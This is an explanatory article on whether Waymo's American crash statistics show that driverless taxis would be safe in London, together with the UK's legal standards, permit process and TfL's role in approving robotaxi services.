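American regulators require companies to report any self-driving car crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag, along with many minor ones. Waymo counts its crashes from these reports, regardless of fault, if the car was driverless and the crash involved contact with it. It leaves out cars waiting in legal parking spaces because police records do not count parked cars as vehicles in a crash. It relies on the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the crash "unknown" if the report has not arrived in time. Only three crashes have been counted as serious, so two late reports of serious injuries could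 lower the reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 91%.

The human crash rate comes from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on all roads except freeways (motorways). Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with human crashes per mile would therefore make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

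American officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

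Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive within each city, because busy central districts have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. If h is the human crash rate in a small area and w is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is

B = Σ wh

summed over all the areas. Waymo cannot do the same for the time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too easy to beat if Waymo's cars drive less at night than other traffic does, and too hard if they drive more.

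The confidence intervals account for chance. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 0.6 would have three or more just as rarely. Those averages are 85% and 99% below the 58 expected crashes, which gives the range. Waymo uses a similar exact method. Its intervals account only for chance, so they would be just as narrow if the human benchmark were wrong.

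In the most recent peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmarks, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). The reductions have held up as the distance driven has grown almost fivefold, so they are unlikely to be due to luck.

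### An outside check

Waymo employees carried out that analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Their rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate.

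The city results in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) differ sharply from Waymo's. The table shows Waymo's injury crashes per million miles beside IIHS's change in police-reportable crashes.

| Area | Human injury crashes | Waymo's | Waymo's reduction | IIHS: all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% | 35% fewer |
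| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% | Not studied |

San Francisco is the most crowded of these places and in that respect the closest to London. Waymo's reduction in injuries is largest there, but its reduction in IIHS's figures is one of the smallest. IIHS included crashes that only damaged property, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the low figure. If San Franciscans seldom report minor damage, human drivers there look safer than they are, which makes Waymo's reduction look smaller. The Austin result is based on very few crashes.

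Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. People in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as people in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have only about a fifth more. This is encouraging for London because it suggests that streets where people often crash are not necessarily as hard for the software. But the human rates may vary partly because police record crashes differently in each city.

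### Criticism and Waymo's replies

The biggest gap in the American safety record is in the data on deaths. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is more deaths per mile than the American average of one in about 80 million. But at that average, 127 million miles would bring 1.6 deaths, so two is close to the expected number. Two deaths are also compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 over that distance. Waymo's research director, Trent Victor, agreed that the company had not driven far enough to judge fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon put the distance needed at about two billion miles, and later at a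 billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

Koopman also objected that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not there is a passenger. Since airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the reduction, and they can't explain why fewer pedestrians are injured.

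A more serious objection for London is that the record pools many versions of the software. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few to analyse. Either way, a version that Waymo adapts for Britain will have no driverless miles of its own when it starts.

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars, which makes it easier to beat. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars made little difference. Waymo has no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

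For a robotaxi, the most relevant comparison may be with professional drivers. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, written with researchers at Hunter College in July 2026, put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, replied that a third of the evidence was a single crash in San Francisco. A Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. If the estimate rests on three crashes, chance affects it so much that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. The study also compared robotaxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles and other cities with people driving in New York, so the streets may explain as much of the difference as the drivers do. Comparing Waymo's American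 rate with that of London's cab drivers would have the same problem.

### Why the mix of streets matters

A car's overall crash rate depends on how often it meets each situation as well as on how well it handles it:

R = Σ er

Here e is the share of miles driven in a situation, r is the crash rate in that situation, and the sum covers every situation. This table uses invented numbers for the same car driving in both cities, with rates in crashes per million miles.

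| Situation | Robotaxi's rate | Human rate | Share of miles in city A | Share of miles in city B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open main road | 0.2 | 2 | 70% | 30% |
| Junction with signals | 0.5 | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| Crowded shopping street | 3 | 5 | 8% | 35% |
| Narrow street with parked cars | 2 | 2 | 2% | 15% |

The robotaxi's overall crash rate is 0.52 in city A (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 3 + 0.02 × 2) and 1.51 in city B. The rate is nearly three times as high in city B, although the software drives the same way in both cities. The human rate rises only from 3.04 to 3.85. A company could truthfully advertise 83% fewer crashes than human drivers in city A, but only 61% fewer in city B.

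With other numbers, the reduction could grow. The calculation also assumes that r stays the same when the car moves to another city, but r may change. A crowded street in London has different signs and habits from one in San Francisco, and traffic drives on the other side of the road. The American record also has no crash rate for situations that never occur in the American cities, such as two cars meeting at a mini-roundabout. Suppose such situations made up 5% of the miles in city B and the robotaxi had 20 crashes per million miles in them. They would add 1.0 crash per million miles to its overall rate, two-thirds as much as all the other streets together.

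Waymo's results by type of crash suggest which of its safety gains could be smaller in London. Collisions between vehicles at junctions account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes Waymo calculates it has avoided. London has fewer crossroads than most American cities and slower traffic, so it may have fewer of these injuries to prevent. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars did have were front-to-rear collisions, mostly other drivers running into them, to judge by IIHS's figures. These would be less severe at London speeds. But a car that often stops for pedestrians gives the people behind it more chances to hit it, and some of those people in London will be cyclists.

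Weather also affects the comparison. Koopman noted that most of the miles come from places with relatively good driving conditions. Neither London nor any of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, but London has many more wet days than Phoenix or Los Angeles.

### Who gets hurt in London

In 2025, 96 people died on London's roads, down from 110 in 2024, while serious injuries rose from 3,597 to 3,900, according to Cycling Industry News (2026). San Francisco had 27 road deaths in 2025, The New Republic reports. Its death rate was about 33 per million residents, compared with about 11 in London.

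Transport for London calculates that people walking, cycling or riding motorcycles made up 81% of those killed or seriously injured in 2025. OnLondon's *TfL reports increase in London road deaths and serious injuries* breaks down serious injuries for the financial year 2024/25. The table compares that breakdown with the injury crashes human drivers would have had on Waymo's American routes.

| Road user | Serious injuries in London | Expected injury crashes, Waymo's five areas |
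|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1,182 (32%) | 93 (9%) |
| Cycling | 1,037 (28%) | 65 (6%) |
| Motorcycling | 783 (21%) | 43 (4%) |
| Everyone else | 702 (19%) | 823 (80%) |

Most of Waymo's evidence concerns collisions between vehicles, while most serious injuries in London happen to people outside cars. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the American one includes minor injuries, which are more common among people inside cars, but the contrast is still large.

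If Waymo's reduction for each group of road users held in London, the overall reduction for London's mix of serious injuries would be about 86%, slightly better than the American figure of 82% for all injuries. The different mix of road users is therefore no reason by itself to expect a worse result. However, the reductions for people outside cars might not hold in London, and they are based on only 24 crashes.

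Motorcyclists are the biggest worry because Waymo's result for them is the least certain in its table and they face by far the greatest danger in London. One motorcyclist died for every 5.6 million motorcycle journeys in 2022, compared with one cyclist for every 62 million cycle journeys, according to Transport for London's *Data shows road fatalities reduced four times more in London*. Waymo's experience with motorcycles filtering through traffic comes mostly from California, and probably very little comes from Phoenix, where it drove a third of the miles.

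Whether cycling in London became safer in 2025 depends on the measure used. Six cyclists died, the second-lowest total ever, and TfL emphasised that the risk of being killed had fallen. But Highways News' *TfL accused of cycling casualty statistics ‘cover up’* reports that 1,196 were killed or seriously injured, up 20.3% from 994. Cycling grew by 12.7%, so deaths and serious injuries per journey rose by about 7%. A robotaxi company that compared itself with London's drivers would need to state both the year and the type of injury.

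### London's drivers as the benchmark

A percentage reduction in crashes depends on how often human drivers crash as well as how often the robotaxi does. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% fewer than the city's human drivers. If Waymo's cars had the same rate in London, and London's human drivers had two injury crashes per million miles, the reduction would be only about two-thirds.

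London probably has fewer road deaths per mile driven than the United States. If the city's motor traffic covers roughly 20 billion miles a year, there is one death for every 210 million miles, compared with one for every 80 million across the United States. Rates of serious injury seem similar, but they are hard to compare because London's figure counts people, Waymo's American benchmark counts vehicles, and the two countries grade injuries differently. On the same mileage assumption, London has 0.2 people killed or seriously injured per million miles, and the benchmark is 0.21 crashed vehicles.

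A fair comparison needs a London benchmark built the same way as Waymo's American ones, from local crash records and weighted by where its cars drive. Waymo is working with the insurer Allianz Partners on safety research for its planned services in London and Munich. That research could produce such a benchmark.

Insurers have a standard way to combine an old record with a new one, called credibility weighting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars that move to new conditions, using Waymo's mileage as the example. In its simplest form, the estimated crash rate is

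Z × (new city's rate) + (1 − Z) × (old cities' rate), where Z = n / (n + K)

n is the distance driven in the new city, and K expresses how far the insurer trusts the old record there. Suppose Waymo drove five million driverless miles in London with six injury crashes, a rate of 1.2 per million, and the insurer set K at ten million. Z would be one third, and the estimate would be 0.85, between the London rate and the American 0.67. An insurer who thought London very different from San Francisco would choose a smaller K, so that London's own miles counted for more.

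Wayve has no driverless record to carry over to London. IIHS notes that Waymo is the only company in its study that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, but it cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

### American failures in 2026

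Crash rates also leave out most failures that hurt nobody. Streetsblog lists robotaxis that stopped in cycle lanes, drove past school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

In January, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California. By Waymo's account, the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries. Collisions like this would probably be more common in London, where parked vehicles line so many streets, although a 20 mph limit makes them easier to survive. The car may have done better than most people could have, but a driver who remembered that it was school time might have approached the SUV more slowly.

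Independence Day crowds left robotaxis stranded in San Francisco on 4 July. A car should stay still once people surround it, so the avoidable error was probably letting the cars drive into streets that were about to fill. This would happen more often in London because of football crowds, marches, the Notting Hill Carnival and New Year's Eve. The police and councils close roads in advance for most big events, so an operator can keep its cars away from them. A march that changes its route is much harder to plan for, and a stranded car on a narrow street could hold up an ambulance.

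*Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November a driverless Waymo tried to pass a California Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. In this manoeuvre, which Americans call a traffic break, officers drive from side to side across the lanes with their lights flashing, often to open a gap so that somebody can clear debris ahead. Software that classified the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle would try to pass it. British police use similar rolling roadblocks on motorways, but London has few motorways, so a robotaxi there would rarely meet one. It would more often meet police motorcyclists who use whistles and hand signals to hold up traffic for an official convoy. A robotaxi that misinterpreted those signals would be moving more slowly than on a freeway, but people would be much closer to it.

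On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on freeways throughout the state, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 American areas and will continue freeway tests with specialists on board, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

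Besides the patrol car, another reason for the suspension was that Waymo's cars had repeatedly had trouble in construction zones, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In London they would meet roadworks far more often, but at much lower speeds. At 65 mph a car reaches cones 60 metres ahead in two seconds, compared with seven at 20 mph. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars would be dangerous at London roadworks. It is better evidence of the limits of an average, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Its cars could have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets and still be unfit for the roads that California closed to them.

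## What must a car prove before it may carry Londoners without a driver?

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must frame their safety principles so that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and so that the roads are safer with the cars than without them. This is a harder standard than the one in Waymo's crash figures, which compare its cars with average American drivers, including drunk and tired ones.

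Courts already hold people to the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and anyone whose driving falls below it commits the offence of careless driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* therefore calls this standard the legal benchmark for human drivers.

A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who can drive well but sometimes don't. Suppose people drive 5% of their miles drunk, distracted or recklessly, and crash eight times as often on those miles. If careful drivers have one crash per million miles, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.35 crashes per million miles. A car with 1.1 crashes per million miles would then crash 19% less often than the average driver, but still more often than a careful one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the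 gap between careful and average drivers is in London.

In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, proposed three possible safety standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, proposes that the cars be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver.

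Some people had told the department that the standard of a competent and careful driver was unambitious for machines that never get tired. Companies answered that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that a higher one would not match draft United Nations rules, which use the same standard. The department worried that asking for more would delay cars that might save lives. That argument works only if the cars are safer on British roads, which the test has to establish.

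### A standard without a number

The consultation includes a draft statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary will use to judge whether a car can drive itself safely. Most of its ten principles describe behaviour also expected of human drivers. The car should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and take care around vulnerable people. It should also follow instructions from the emergency services and drive only in the conditions its makers designed it for.

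None of the principles sets a numerical target. The department considered one, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met it. Fifteen cars driving 200 km a day would cover about 680,000 miles in a year. If human drivers had two injury crashes per million miles, they would average 1.4 over that distance and have none in about one year out of four. A year without an injury crash would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers.

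Crash rates also differ between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and crash figures are available only once the cars are on the streets. These are good reasons not to use crashes as the entry test, but a test of driving behaviour can have a pass mark too. The British driving test allows a learner up to 15 minor faults and no serious ones in about 40 minutes. The government's examiners have adapted their framework to assess self-driving cars, but the draft principles don't say how many faults a car may make, or over what distance.

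A short test works for people partly because someone who can handle one junction can usually handle the next. Software may drive well for 40 minutes and still fail to recognise a mobility scooter. The department assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will have a similar safety record. This is the weakest step in its reasoning, because a rare fault might not show up in any test of behaviour. The Act requires ministers to check the fleet's record every year, which could expose such a fault, but only after it had put people at risk.

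The tenth principle, which matters most for London, is that any comparison with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's American comparison would not meet this principle by itself, but it could support a wider argument that the software is safe.

The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the department does not appear to have published the final statement. It will guide the full approval system, due in the second half of 2027. Until then, officials are applying the same standard of a competent and careful driver through a pilot scheme.

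### Two legal routes

A company can carry passengers in a self-driving car under a private hire licence or an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit. The permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026 under the *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (SI 2026/439).

| | Private hire licence | APS permit for a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | A licensed private hire driver | Nobody |
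| Who is responsible for the driving? | That driver | The companies running the service; the insurer pays for crashes the car causes while driving itself |
| Who grants it? | TfL | The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), if TfL consents |
| Does anyone certify that the car can drive alone? | No | Yes, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) advises and the transport secretary decides |
| How long does it last? | One year for the approval TfL gave Wayve and Uber | Probably 12 to 18 months at most |

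The law distinguishes sharply between a car that a person is watching and one that nobody needs to watch. The Law Commissions' report, which Lewis quotes, gives the reason: "Humans either pay attention or they do not." Once a company tells the person in the driver's seat to stop watching, it can't fairly blame that person for missing a cyclist.

The Act also allows permits for trials with safety drivers, but for the pilot, DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* invites applications only from companies that plan to operate without them. The regulations allow permits of up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*, but pilot permits will be much shorter.

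### The evidence for a permit

A company first discusses its plans with the agencies, which may ask for a demonstration before they accept a formal application. It then needs three approvals, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026).

- **A vehicle special order** exempts the car from rules it cannot follow. For example, a driverless taxi would break a 1986 regulation against leaving a vehicle unattended.
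- **A listing** records that the car can safely and lawfully drive itself in at least some situations. It can restrict the car to certain streets, or to days without snow.
- **The APS permit** allows the company to carry passengers.

VCA, which approves new vehicle models, assesses the car for the special order and the listing. DVSA, which runs the driving test, assesses the passenger service. The two agencies can work at the same time.

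The company's main evidence is its safety case, a structured argument that the car is free from "unreasonable risk" and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. To claim that its car gives way at zebra crossings, for example, the company would have to describe the situations in which the car might fail to do so, such as when a child is hidden behind a van, and support the claim with results from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

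VCA checks the safety case by auditing how the company develops and tests its software, examining the evidence, and running its own spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. It must also judge whether the company's simulations are credible. Outsiders cannot yet do this for Wayve's or Waymo's world models.

The company must also show what happens when the car needs help. Remote staff may advise the software, for instance about a police officer's signals, but they may not drive the car. The company has to test the connection's delay and coverage and show what the car does if the signal drops.

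DVSA's part of the assessment is mostly about passengers. The company has to explain how a disabled person would get out in an emergency, how staff would respond if somebody threatened a passenger, and how firefighters could stop the car or move it if it was damaged. DVSA reads the plans, visits the control centre and inspects the cars. It also consults the emergency services and any highway authority the service would substantially affect, which in London could include boroughs as well as TfL.

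The published guidance sets no minimum distance for testing in London and no maximum rate of takeovers. Wayve and Waymo, whose methods differ, can therefore make different arguments, but outsiders cannot tell in advance how good a car has to be. One company could present a million supervised kilometres in London and another mostly American mileage and simulation, and VCA would have to decide whether each had shown enough.

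After the permit starts, the company must report any collision, injury or dangerous near miss within 24 hours. It must also report traffic offences and any failure to bring the car to a safe stop. It must tell VCA before making a significant change to the software, so that a new version can't run under the old one's approval without VCA's knowledge. The department intends to publish information from the pilots but has not said which figures it will include.

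No operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London by 4 September, The Next Web reported. It is unclear whether any company has submitted a full permit application since. In July, the industry body techUK said TfL was considering "pilot applications", but did not name the applicants or the legal route. TfL approved Wayve and Uber's private hire service within a fortnight, so techUK may have been referring to that service.

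### What the September service can show

Wayve and Uber used the private hire route for their September service of up to 15 cars. Ingham (2026), in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*, reported the licences on 6 August. The licences let the companies open the service before anyone had certified that the software could drive alone. TfL's usual concern with a modified private hire car is whether the changes add risk for the public, and these cars have a trained driver at the controls.

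Wayve (2026) announced at the launch that anyone who requests an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may get one of the cars at no extra cost. The service covers all of London except the airports, but this doesn't show that the software can handle every street, because the driver can take over when it can't get past an obstacle such as a blocked lane in Soho. A driverless car would have to stay within the area and conditions in its listing, which would probably be much narrower at first.

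A clean crash record would also be easy to misread. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 10,000 km, and the safety drivers catch 99 out of every 100. Fifteen cars driving 200 km a day would cover about 1.1 million km in the year and have about one crash. Without the safety drivers, they would have about 110. The service's crash record therefore depends heavily on how alert the drivers are, and its takeover records are a much better guide to how well the software drives.

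Those records could become part of a safety case, since the Department for Transport accepts evidence from supervised trials. The service also tests some of what passengers would have to do alone, such as unlocking the car and starting the trip through Uber's app. A screen shows them the car's planned path. But as long as someone is in the front seat, the companies can't learn how a passenger copes alone in a car that stops halfway down a dark street, or whether remote staff can resolve the problem before the queue behind blocks the road.

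### TfL's yes or no

TfL has a veto over driverless taxis but does not run the permit scheme. DVSA asks TfL for consent, and TfL has six weeks to answer, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). If TfL fails to answer, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the Act gives the company no specific right of appeal.

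TfL can consider how many cars a company wants, where they will wait between trips, whether disabled people can use them and how the service fits the Mayor's transport policies. It doesn't have to assess the driving, which is VCA's job. This division makes sense for something like a sensor fault, which is the same in London as in Leeds. It works less well for judging whether the car can cope with Oxford Street at Christmas, which takes both TfL's knowledge of the street and VCA's knowledge of the software. TfL can raise such concerns with DVSA, which must consult it about the effect on TfL's roads.

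TfL cannot attach conditions to its consent, so it has to negotiate any changes before DVSA formally requests it. If a company later wants more cars, it needs TfL's consent again, so TfL could agree to a small fleet and see how it performs. But only DVSA can suspend or withdraw a permit, though it has to consider TfL's views first.

TfL has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide, but had given no date by October. According to The Londoner, anonymous sources told the Financial Times that the missed launch dates were due to TfL's failure to produce the guidance. The Londoner argues that the causes were more complicated. No company had finished the first stage by September, which supports this view because it means TfL was not yet the only obstacle. The missing guidance could still have slowed the companies down, because they would be reluctant to build a service around rules they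 hadn't seen.

### The Assembly's investigation

The London Assembly Transport Committee spent the summer of 2026 investigating driverless taxis, though it has no power to approve or ban them. Its witnesses included academics, taxi and private hire drivers, operators, officials, and experts from San Francisco and Oslo. The London Assembly's *DfT v TfL* (2026) announced the final report on 12 October.

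The London Assembly Transport Committee found "considerable uncertainty" about many of the promised benefits. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims, and the committee was not convinced that American results would apply to London's roads. It also heard no convincing plan for a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill in a driverless car. The cars on trial cannot take wheelchairs, and no driver would be there to help an older or disabled person get in.

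Some of these objections would stand even if the software drove perfectly. Caroline Russell, the committee's chair, had already said in August that she would not expect TfL to consent to driverless running yet. Her reason was passenger safeguarding, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). A company could therefore satisfy VCA that its car is as safe as a careful driver and still fail to get TfL's consent.

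The public was doubtful too. YouGov surveyed 1,053 Londoners for the committee between 12 and 19 June. The London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026) reports that 42% opposed the cars, 29% supported them and 29% took neither side. Sampling error could make the 13-point gap about five points too large or too small, so opponents almost certainly outnumbered supporters. The most common worry was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%), followed by road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%).

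These answers are evidence of what Londoners fear, not of how the cars drive. They came before anyone in London could book even a supervised ride, and opinion may change in either direction as people use the cars or get stuck behind them. In the Department for Transport's workshops, people accepted the careful and competent standard more readily once they understood it was higher than the average driver's.

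On 3 December, the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called on the Mayor and TfL to study a different use of the technology, a model led by public transport.

### Who should have the last word?

Under present law, ministers and TfL can each veto a permit. The committee wants TfL, which already licenses the city's taxis and private hire cars, to grant permits instead of ministers. Wright finds the committee's case persuasive. *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* reports that Andy Lord, who runs TfL, told the committee in March that there was a "risk" of the government "cutting across London's devolution powers". The Department for Transport replied that no permit can go ahead in London without TfL's consent, and that Parliament fully scrutinised this arrangement before it became law.

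Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to different powers. TfL can prevent a service from starting, but DVSA writes the conditions, receives the incident reports and decides whether the service should stop. The London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026) quotes a letter in which the department described the local role as being to "consider local impacts and suitability".

The best argument for national control is that checking a safety case for a learned driving system takes specialists, and it would be wasteful for every city to hire its own. But TfL could take over the permits and still leave the technical assessment to VCA. It could then set conditions for London, such as keeping the cars away from school streets at the end of the school day, and suspend a service that kept blocking buses. The drawback is that conditions would differ from city to city, which would be a nuisance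 for companies that want to operate across the country.

TfL's veto also covers only passenger services. Lord confirmed that companies could apply to use driverless vehicles for other purposes, such as delivering shopping and food, without TfL's approval. Those vehicles would have to deal with the same cyclists, parked vans and narrow streets as taxis.
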